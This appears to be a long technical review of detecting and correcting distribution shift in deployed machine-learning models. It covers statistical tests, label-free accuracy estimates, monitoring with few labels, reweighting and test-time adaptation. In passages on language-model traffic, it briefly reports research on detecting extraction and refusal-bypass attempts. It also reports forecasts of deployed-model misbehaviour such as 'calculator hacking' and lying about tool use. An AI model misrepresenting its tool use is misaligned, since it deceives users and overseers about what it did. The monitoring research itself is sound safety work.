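The first column is strong evidence against using the limits for small groups. The second is weaker evidence against them than the paper suggests. The paper treats the lack of alarms among 500 borrowers as a failure, but a true index of 0.1 is on the border between doing nothing and investigating, so Lewis's rule wouldn't require a new model anyway.

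Potgieter and colleagues instead choose the largest acceptable change in any category's share, for example 5 percentage points, and then test whether the data show a larger one. The test's critical value depends on the sample size, so a trivial change no longer triggers an alarm just because the sample is large. Somebody must still decide what change is acceptable, and the paper gives a formula that can help. If no category's share changes by more than δ, a bank's average default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the default rates in all categories.

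The same formula works for errors. In the vision example the error rates are 2% and 20%, which add up to 22%. A team that can tolerate one extra percentage point of error could set δ to 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points. This assumes that the error rate within each category stays the same.

### Comparing images and text

Photos and messages don't fall into ready-made categories, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 numbers. So developers usually reduce each input to a shorter list of numbers before comparing the training and deployment data.

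One option is to calculate an embedding of each input and apply the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between the datasets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ are two different training inputs, y and y′ are two different live inputs, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is k = exp(−distance² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how fast it falls. To simplify the vision example, we can set k to 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.82 within the training data, 0.52 within the live data and 0.42 between them, so MMD² = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.50.

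A permutation test checks whether such a value could be due to chance. The software mixes the two datasets, repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a value at least as large as the real one. The test works for any distance.

Developers can also use black-box shift detection, which compares the model's outputs on the two datasets. In the infection example from the first section, suppose a model flags everyone who coughs. It flags 24% of people when 20% are infected, but 13.5% when 5% are infected. The developer can see that something has changed without knowing who is infected. The method would miss this change if the model flagged infected and uninfected people equally often. Comparing only the average output can also miss changes because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one change among a bank's applicants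 may raise the predicted risk while another lowers it, leaving the average the same.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If they have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on equal numbers of new examples from each. In the vision example, the best rule is to label every daytime image "training" and every night-time image "live". This rule is right for 90% of the training images and 60% of the live ones, or 75% overall. On 100 held-out images, random guessing would score 75% or more less than once in a million attempts. The developer can also inspect the live inputs that the classifier most easily distinguishes from the training inputs.

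### How many examples a test needs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They changed the test pictures in many ways, such as by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class. The table shows how often each method detected a change at a significance level of 5%, averaged over all the changes.

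| Method | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, a KS test for each | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Model outputs, a KS test for each class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compressed pictures, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier that separates the datasets | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing model outputs worked best overall, and developers already have the model they need to do it. The classifier did badly with few pictures, partly because it needs half of them for training. Comparing outputs detected large changes more than half the time with only 20 pictures, but needed 10,000 to detect small ones as often. With 1,000 pictures, it succeeded 84% of the time when all of them were altered and 54% when a tenth were. The averages depend on which changes the researchers chose, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often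 a test will succeed elsewhere.

The tests also detected a difference between the digit dataset's original training and test pictures, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not noticeably harm the classifier's performance.

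Ready-made tools now offer many of these tests. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photos and applied them to others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the most difficult photos. They then tested groups of 16, 32 and 64 of these photos with two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. One test, related to the KS test, detected the change consistently even with 16 photos, while another rarely detected it unless the groups were larger. However, their score counts only groups from the new collection, so a test that always raised an alarm would get 100%.

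Judging photos one at a time was much less reliable. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar photos, the methods in a third library would also have flagged 83–88% of the familiar ones. A difference too slight to detect in any single photo can be obvious in the average of 64, but a drone then has to collect 64 photos before it can react.

The sample size in these calculations is the number of independent examples, which may be much smaller than the number of files. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses a dataset with about four images per examination, and it selects and shuffles whole examinations in its tests because images of the same patient resemble one another. A test on Amazon's warehouse pictures would also have to group them, by fork.

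### Tests on language-model traffic

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how prompts to a real chatbot vary, using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared sets of 1,000 English prompts with MAUVE, a score that groups the prompts' embeddings into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread across them. Sets with the same distribution score close to 1.

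They also fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the same source as the test prompts and one on prompts from elsewhere. GPT-4o compared their answers, and the last column shows how often the second copy lost.

| Prompts compared | MAUVE | Losses of the model trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | 0.96 | not tested |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 | 87% |
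| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% |

The other scores can't be interpreted without the random samples, because even two samples from the same source don't score exactly 1. The choice of measure also matters, since perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) barely distinguished the real changes from random variation.

MAUVE would have been a poor guide to harm in this experiment. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, but the losses between user groups were twice as high, perhaps because the two models compared over time shared much of their training data. The low score for places also calls for caution, because a few heavy users who sent the same template repeatedly may account for much of the difference between, say, California and Tokyo.

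The best test depends on how the text has changed. In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang tested changes that rearranged the embeddings without moving their average. On these changes, a method that examines how the embeddings connect into clusters reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD. Conventional methods were better when the mix of topics changed, and all methods had only moderate success with changes of style.

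Comparing groups of prompts can also reveal attacks. Someone who wants to copy a model by collecting its answers may send thousands of questions that each look harmless. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore compares windows of traffic with normal traffic and sets the threshold to keep false alarms rare. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a similar test to a model's internal values to find attempts to bypass its refusals. Such attempts are hard to detect because they make up only a small part of the traffic. Rabanser and colleagues had the same difficulty when they altered a tenth of their pictures.

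Developers who have both old and new conversations can measure how the difference between them affects a model's behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. They used the results to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They later repeated this with GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the two rates of misbehavior to isolate the effect of the prompts.

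The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses the search tool only to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test of the prompts alone would therefore have missed the main source of this error.

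Older public prompts can also be useful. When Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat instead of recent private conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, their forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about 3 on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, because WildChat contains little agentic work.

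OpenAI also reports that models don't seem able to distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones. This check resembles the classifier test but provides weaker evidence, because a classifier trained on both kinds of conversation can learn differences that a model wouldn't detect without that training.

### Many features and repeated tests

A developer who tests 100 independent features at the 5% level should expect five false alarms even if nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. A single test run every day gives a false alarm about every 20 days. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a free testing tool, describes two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 features would need a p-value below 0.0005. It limits the chance of any false alarm but makes small changes harder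 to detect. Controlling the false discovery rate instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. At 5%, a list of 20 flagged features would contain about one false alarm, which may be acceptable if somebody will inspect the list anyway.

Corrections for chance don't remove alarms about real but unimportant changes. According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), engineers at Meta could make alerts more precise by adjusting thresholds by hand, but this took so much work that they eventually stopped doing it. Checking every feature separately and in the same way also caused false alarms. But a bug often breaks just one feature, so an alert is much more useful if it names that feature.

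### Changes that no comparison of inputs can detect

No function of the inputs can reveal a change in p(y|x) alone. When the clinic from the first section lowers its limit for diagnosing hypertension, for example, the distribution of its patients' blood pressure readings doesn't change. The expected values of all the distances above therefore don't increase, and every test raises an alarm only as often as it would by chance, however large the sample. Comparing embeddings or model outputs doesn't help either, because the software calculates both from the same readings.

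*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in two datasets, where changing only the relationship between inputs and outcomes left every monitored quantity exactly the same. The mathematical argument already guaranteed this result, so the experiment only verifies the software. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar limit for scores that estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. If those scores depend only on the inputs, no combination of them can detect such a change better than chance.

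In practice, p(y|x) often changes together with the inputs. When the Celsius fault turned a reading of 68 into 20, the readings changed too, and a KS test would have detected the shift. But the test would have given the same kind of alarm for a cold week, when the model might have worked well.

A change in the model or its software also doesn't show up in the inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a simple way to look for one, which is to send the same prompts to a language-model service repeatedly and apply a permutation test to the probabilities of the first output token. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it found dozens of unannounced changes across hundreds of services. If a service doesn't return probabilities, a developer can compare features of its output text, as *You've Changed* (2025) does with KS tests. Neither method would help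 the clinic, because its model still gives the same answer to the same reading. The clinic would need some recent diagnoses to discover that the answer is now wrong.

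## Telling whether a shift does harm when correct answers are missing

Comparing inputs can show that deployment differs from training, but not whether the difference matters. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful only if it raises the model's error by more than a tolerance the developer has set. Retraining after a benign shift costs money and may bring no benefit. But developers can't measure the error directly without correct answers.

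### Large shifts without harm and small shifts with it

Suppose the error rate eᵢ within each category of input stays the same and only the shares change, from pᵢ in training to qᵢ in live use. Then

change in error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · eᵢ

The distances in the previous section depend only on p and q, but harm also depends on e. If a vision model gets 2% of day images and 2% of night images wrong, night images could rise from 10% to 90% of the total without changing its overall error. But if 2% of images start arriving upside down and the model gets all of them wrong, its error nearly doubles, to 0.98 × 2% + 2% = 3.96%, even though no type of image has changed its share of the total by more than two percentage points.

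People can't easily guess which changes will do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network only on unaltered pictures of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Blurring a digit or drawing a zigzag across it did not consistently harm the network's performance, but moving the digit within the picture did, although that would hardly bother a person.

The size of a data pipeline fault is an equally poor guide to the harm it does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a failed database lookup can empty a whole group of columns with little effect on the model, while a short delay in one other feature can do serious damage.

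### Answers that arrive late or never

Leest and colleagues give two other examples of outcomes that, like loan defaults, take time to appear. A bank may discover fraud only when a customer complains or disputes the payment, and a subscription service can count lost customers only after a period of inactivity.

Other labels never arrive, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call these selective labels, because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A bank that checks its model only on the loans it granted may get a precise estimate of how well the model works for those borrowers, but not for everyone who applies. The paper's method corrects for this selection and for covariate shift together, provided that the selection depended only on recorded features.

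### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If a model were right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence is usually higher than their accuracy.

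Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple alternative called Average Thresholded Confidence. It needs labelled held-out data from the training conditions and unlabelled live inputs. The developer first finds a threshold t for which

share of held-out inputs with confidence above t = accuracy on held-out inputs

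and then uses the same threshold on the live inputs:

estimated live accuracy = share of live inputs with confidence above t

Suppose a model labels photos "cat" or "dog" and is right on 90 of 100 held-out photos. The developer sets t to 0.7 because the model's confidence is above 0.7 on 90 of the 100. The table shows what happens with two sets of 100 live photos. In the first, many photos are blurred. In the second, 30 photos show hairless cats, a breed missing from the training data, and the model confidently labels them all "dog".

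| | Held-out photos | Blurred photos | With hairless cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.7 | 90 (86 correct) | 75 (70 correct) | 93 (60 correct) |
| Confidence below 0.7 | 10 (4 correct) | 25 (5 correct) | 7 (3 correct) |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 75% | 93% |
| Real accuracy | 90% | 75% | 63% |

The method works on the blurred photos, even though it is wrong about some of them, because the five confident mistakes balance the five correct answers with low confidence. The hairless cats add 30 confident mistakes, which upsets this balance and pushes the estimate above even the held-out accuracy.

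Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested the methods on new photos that other researchers had collected for the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. The best version of the threshold method had an average error of 0.8 percentage points in estimating accuracy. Average confidence had an error of 18.1 points, or 6.0 after a standard correction for overconfidence. But when familiar categories contained new subgroups, as with the hairless cats, the threshold method's average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four test sets, though this was still lower than the other tested methods' errors.

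A single threshold also works badly if some classes are rare in the training data, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fit a separate threshold for each predicted class. This reduced the average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points over 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks. But when the live photos showed only the two rarest classes, estimates with such class-by-class corrections were still off by 21.7 points, compared with 27.0 without them.

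### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare several models that all fit the training data and look for inputs on which they disagree. If two models give different answers for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Widespread disagreement on live inputs is therefore a warning that the training data don't determine the correct answers for those inputs.

An earlier method, Detectron, trains additional models to agree with the original on the training data but to disagree with it on live inputs as much as possible. This means keeping the training data available and training new models during deployment. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M, which has three steps:

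1. **Train.** The developer trains the model with a special last layer, which produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of one fixed output. Software can draw many alternative sets of predictions from it, and the average serves as the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a random group of held-out inputs, say 50, and draws alternative predictions for them. It records the largest share of the 50 on which any one set differs from the normal predictions. Repeating this with many groups shows how much disagreement is usual.
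3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with 50 live inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, for example, 90% of the held-out groups.

If 90% of the held-out groups have a maximum disagreement below 16%, a live group with 24% triggers an alarm. When nothing has changed, about 10% of groups should trigger a false alarm. The second and third steps don't need labels.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which the shift was known to harm the model: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer collection of everyday photos, and tissue images from different hospitals. Each cell shows how often a method detected the harmful shift with 10 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm level of 10%.

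| Dataset | D3M | Detectron | Comparing model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 38% / 69% | 24% / 82% | 13% / 46% |
| Everyday photos | 40% / 74% | 37% / 83% | 7% / 12% |
| Tissue images | 89% / 99% | 97% / 96% | 16% / 87% |

D3M came close to Detectron on the images without needing the training data, but it was erratic on the heart records. Its detection rate there was 25% with 20 inputs, lower than with 10, and with 50 inputs the standard deviation between training runs was 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the results are noisy and that the method needs careful tuning. One of its settings can produce perfect detection by making the alarm go off all the time.

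The shifts in these three datasets all did harm, so the datasets can't show whether D3M ignores benign shifts. To test this, the researchers used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, became clearly worse as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected this, but so did every other method in the comparison, so D3M's advantage in this test was that it raised few false alarms in the later years.

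Disagreement misses the same kind of error as confidence does. The alternative predictions all come from one network and one training set, so they may all be "dog" when the image shows a hairless cat.

### The same inputs can mean different error rates

Better engineering can't remove this weakness entirely. Garg and colleagues proved that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the live inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also fixes p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. Every label-free estimate therefore relies on such an assumption, whether or not its developers state it.

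The infection example from the first section shows why. A model flags everyone who coughs, and the share of people who cough falls from 24% to 13.5%. There are at least two explanations:

| | Infections became rarer (label shift) | Fewer people cough, but a cough means the same as before (covariate shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a coughing person is infected | 30% | 67% |
| Flagged people who are healthy | 70% | 33% |
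| Overall error | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The inputs and the model's outputs are identical in both columns, so no program given only these can determine which column is right. The overall error was 12% before the change and is lower in both columns. But a clinic that treats everyone the model flags would want to know whether a third of those people are healthy or more than two thirds are.

Leest and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong assumption. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service, partly from how much each customer listens. Recorded listening can fall because customers have lost interest, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database lookup fails and the software fills in zeros for customers who are as active as ever.

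The researchers simulated both causes and compared two estimates of the model's F1 score. This score, between 0 and 1, combines the share of departing customers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Importance weighting assumes the customers have changed. Optimal transport pairs live records with similar labelled ones and copies their labels, which assumes only the way their data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

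| Cause of the fall | Assuming no change at all | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Lookup fails for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When it didn't, the estimate was worse than simply reusing the old score.

A developer can use the pipeline's records to find out what went wrong, then reproduce the fault on labelled data. Suppose the log shows that age is missing for 60% of live customers. The developer deletes the age of 60% of the labelled customers, fills the gaps with the live system's default value, and runs the model on the result. Importance weights, calculated only from features the fault didn't affect, then account for changes among the customers. Repeating the test without the fault gives an estimate of how much accuracy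 a repair would restore, which helps a team decide what to fix first.

In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. The main experiments assumed that the developer had already identified every fault, so the method is most useful after a schema check or a replay test has found one. For instance, the developer of the phone app could apply the faulty pixel conversion to the labelled test photos and measure the loss directly.

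### What a hundred labels can show

A developer who can obtain even a few correct answers avoids most of these assumptions. If the developer labels 100 randomly chosen live inputs by hand and finds that the model was right on 80, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 87%. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 80 or more right, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 80 or fewer right.

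| Labelled inputs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 78% to 82% |

If the model had scored 95% on a large held-out set, 100 labels are enough to show that it has become worse, but they aren't enough if it had scored 85%, which lies inside the interval. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

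The result is valid for any kind of shift. It would reveal both the hairless cats and the change in the definition of hypertension, even though comparing inputs cannot detect the latter. But the sample has to be random, so one can't rely on customer complaints or granted loans.

Proving that a model meets a target can take many more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, consider systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Suppose at least 90% of the answers should be correct, the real figure is 95%, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of certifying a system that misses the target. With 179 labelled answers, the developer then has an 80% chance of proving that the system meets the target. Separate guarantees for 50 groups of users require 450 labelled answers per group. If the real figure is only 91%, each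 group requires 13,407, because 91% is so close to the target.

### Monitoring the error over time

A developer who labels a few inputs every day will want to check the result every day, but ordinary confidence limits would then cause too many false alarms, just as repeated tests on inputs do. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use limits that remain valid however often anyone looks at them. Their test works as follows:

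1. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and the highest acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From labelled held-out data, the software calculates an upper limit U for the model's original error.
3. After each new live label, it calculates a lower limit Lₜ for the average live error so far.
4. It raises an alarm if Lₜ > U + tolerance.

Each limit usually gets half of δ, so the chance that Lₜ is ever above the true average error is at most δ/2. The test needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels may arrive late or in batches.

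This protection makes the test slower. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 held-out examples, U was about 2.5 points above the measured original error. With a measured error of 10%, U would be 12.5% and the alarm threshold 17.5%. If the real error rose to 16%, it would exceed the tolerated 15%, but the test would probably never raise an alarm.

Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm further. Suppose the model has an error of 10% on its first 1,000 labelled inputs, and the error then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 600 labels to reach 17.5%, and the lower limit takes longer still. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and reacting to whichever raises an alarm first. But this gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, or 100 steps for δ = 1%, so false alarms will eventually occur.

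### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends this kind of monitoring to live data with no labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that, without labels, the method's limit on false alarms depends on assumptions about the model's confidence that are hard to check. They keep a few real labels and add labels predicted by a second model, such as a larger language model that judges the answers.

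In its simplest form, the estimate of the live error is

predicted error on unlabelled inputs + (real error − predicted error) on labelled inputs

Suppose the judge marks 20% of 1,500 answers wrong. People then check another 100 answers and find 30% wrong, while the judge marks only 22% of the same 100 wrong. The judge's figure is 8 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 8% = 28%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the answers people checked correct for the judge's mistakes on average. The software can also give the judge's verdicts less weight if its past verdicts have been unhelpful.

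Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to photos, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with labels alone at about step 800. A method without labels never raised one. In the second experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the test with labels alone at about step 530.

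The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. The alarm came earlier with a better judge. For the language model, it came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but at step 509 with a model of 3 billion parameters.

False alarms stayed below the chosen limit in the language-model experiment, as the theory requires. But the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed every alarm further. Even with the best judge, the alarm came 250 steps after the questions became harder. A product that labels one answer an hour would have given worse answers for more than ten days before the alarm.

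### When the system can decline to answer

A system that can pass difficult cases to a person can also limit harm by answering less often. Priye and colleagues tested this with a model that sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the categories. The system answers only if a reliability score is above a threshold that the researchers set using labelled data.

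When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct. They then reweighted the labelled data to match the new share and chose a new threshold. This raised the figure to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. That correction used the exact shares, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift. With weights estimated from unlabelled requests, the system answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the study's usual target of 90%.

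In a second test, they left the requests unchanged and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors, as would happen if a company changed its categories. Reweighting can't help here, because each input is as common as before, so every weight is 1. When 5% of such answers became wrong, the system reached 91.3% again with new labels, but it answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no threshold met the target, so the system stopped answering.

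New labels help only if someone knows they are needed. The researchers also ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had become wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. Detecting small changes requires many labels. A single test at the 5% level would require about 540 labels to detect a rise in error from 5% to 7.5% four times out of five. If people label 5% of the traffic, collecting that many labels takes about 10,800 requests.

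## Retraining, reweighting and adapting a model to its deployment condition

A developer who has found a harmful shift can change the training data, correct the model's outputs or change the model itself. Which of these is possible depends mainly on the data available from deployment.

| Method | Data it needs | Shift it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, multi-condition training | Training data only | Covariate shifts that the developer foresaw |
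| Importance weighting | Unlabelled live inputs | Covariate shift, if the training data cover every kind of live input |
| Label-shift correction | Unlabelled live inputs | Label shift |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled live inputs | Some covariate shifts, such as noise and blur |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled live inputs | Any type, including concept shift |

None of these methods is a substitute for correcting a fault in the code.

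### Training on varied data

Data augmentation creates new training examples by altering old ones in ways that leave the correct answer unchanged, such as darkening a photo. Multi-condition training uses examples from several real or simulated conditions. To prepare a speech model for kitchens, software can add noise to studio recordings:

noisy recording = speech + a · noise

If the speech and noise recordings have equal power, scaling the noise by a = 0.32 gives it about a tenth of the speech's power (0.32² ≈ 0.1), which is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 decibels. A developer would use many values of a and many kinds of noise, and keep some clean speech.

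Training then minimises the average loss over all the alterations t:

average over t, x and y of loss(f(t(x)), y)

This average covers only the alterations the developer included. If the software varies brightness between half and double the normal level, the loss doesn't include photos at a tenth of normal brightness or blurred photos. The network may still handle both, but the training doesn't ensure it. Similarly, adding fan noise to recordings doesn't prepare a speech model for echoes.

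Training data can include the right kind of variation but over too small a range. This may be why random rotations and flips in training didn't protect the networks in the ML-EXray tests from images turned by 90 degrees.

An alteration must also preserve the label. Mirroring a photo of a dog does, but mirroring a street scene turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. Augmentation is one of the safer methods without an expert, because common training software includes it and anyone can check a sample of the altered photos. The resulting model still needs testing on real inputs from the place of use.

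### Reweighting the training examples

Importance weights can correct a model's training as well as its test score. The developer multiplies the loss on each training example by that example's weight. In the day and night example from the first section, the weight is 6 for each night image and 0.444 for each day image.

If nobody has sorted the images into day and night, the developer can estimate the weights with the kind of classifier described earlier, which separates training inputs from an equal number of live ones. If c(x) is the probability it gives that x is a live input, then

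w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Night images make up 60% of the live inputs and 10% of the training inputs, so a good classifier gives a night image c = 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857. The weight is 0.857 / 0.143, which is again 6.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. The effective sample size estimates how much information remains:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 900 day and 100 night images, the weights add up to 400 + 600 = 1,000 and their squares to 178 + 3,600 = 3,778. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 3,778, or about 265. The 1,000 weighted images are therefore worth roughly as much as 265 images collected in deployment. If only 10 of the 1,000 were night images, each night image would have a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would fall to 28.

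Developers often cap large weights to limit this loss. A cap of 3 raises the effective sample size to 455, but it also reduces the night images' share of the total weight from 60% to 43%. As a result, the estimated deployment error is 9.7%, when the true figure is 12.8%.

Reweighted training fails under the same conditions as a reweighted test score, for example when the training data contain no night images. It may also have little effect on a large neural network, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight.

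When the data fall into a few known categories, a developer can calculate the weights by hand and check the effective sample size. Weights that a classifier estimates for photos or text are much harder to check, and an expert should review them. If more night images are easy to collect, collecting them is usually better than reweighting.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the rate at which a model predicts each class reveals how common the classes have become. In the infection example, a model flags everyone who coughs, which means 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. If π is the unknown share of infected people, then

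share flagged = 0.8 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π)

When the share flagged falls to 13.5%, the solution is π = (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 5%. With more classes, each class has one such equation, and the coefficients come from labelled held-out data.

The developer can then correct the model's probabilities without retraining it, by multiplying each by the new share of its class divided by the old share. Infections fell from 20% to 5% of the population, a factor of 0.25, and the uninfected share rose from 80% to 95%, a factor of 1.1875. For a coughing patient, the old probabilities were 67% and 33%:

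0.667 × 0.25 = 0.167 and 0.333 × 1.1875 = 0.396

0.167 / (0.167 + 0.396) = 30%

This matches the result in the first section.

The estimate is useful only if the model separates the classes well. With 1,000 patients in deployment, chance variation in the share flagged gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8% for π. If the model instead flagged 30% of infected and 20% of uninfected people, the interval would extend about 25 percentage points in each direction.

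Wrongly assuming label shift does more damage. If the share flagged fell because of the covariate shift described in the previous section, the formula still gives 5%, although 13.6% of people are now infected. Sometimes the mistake is obvious because the result is impossible. For example, if only 8% of people were flagged, the formula would give a negative share of infected people. A developer without training in machine learning can do the arithmetic, but somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether label shift is plausible.

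### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known method is Tent, from 2021. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares Tent with a simpler method that consists only of Tent's first stage.

Many image networks contain normalization layers, which rescale an internal value z:

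z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the value's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are numbers the network learned. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 4. For a value of 14, the fraction is (14 − 10) / 4 = 1. If dark photos halve all the values, the 14 becomes 7 and the fraction becomes (7 − 10) / 4 = −0.75. But if the software recalculates μ and σ from a batch of dark photos, it gets 5 and 2, and the fraction is (7 − 5) / 2 = 1 again.

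Tent repeats these steps for each batch of live inputs:

1. Recalculate μ and σ from the batch.
2. Make predictions and calculate their average entropy, where the entropy of one prediction is −Σ p · log p over all classes.
3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, and leave the rest of the network as it is.
4. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Tent minimizes entropy, so it makes predictions more confident, which helps if the answer the model rates most probable is usually right. But a network that confidently gives the same answer to every input also has very low entropy, and minimizing entropy doesn't rule this out.

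Guha Majumdar and Saha tested both methods on small photos from ten categories with 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Each batch contained 200 photos. The table shows average accuracy.

| Severity | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |

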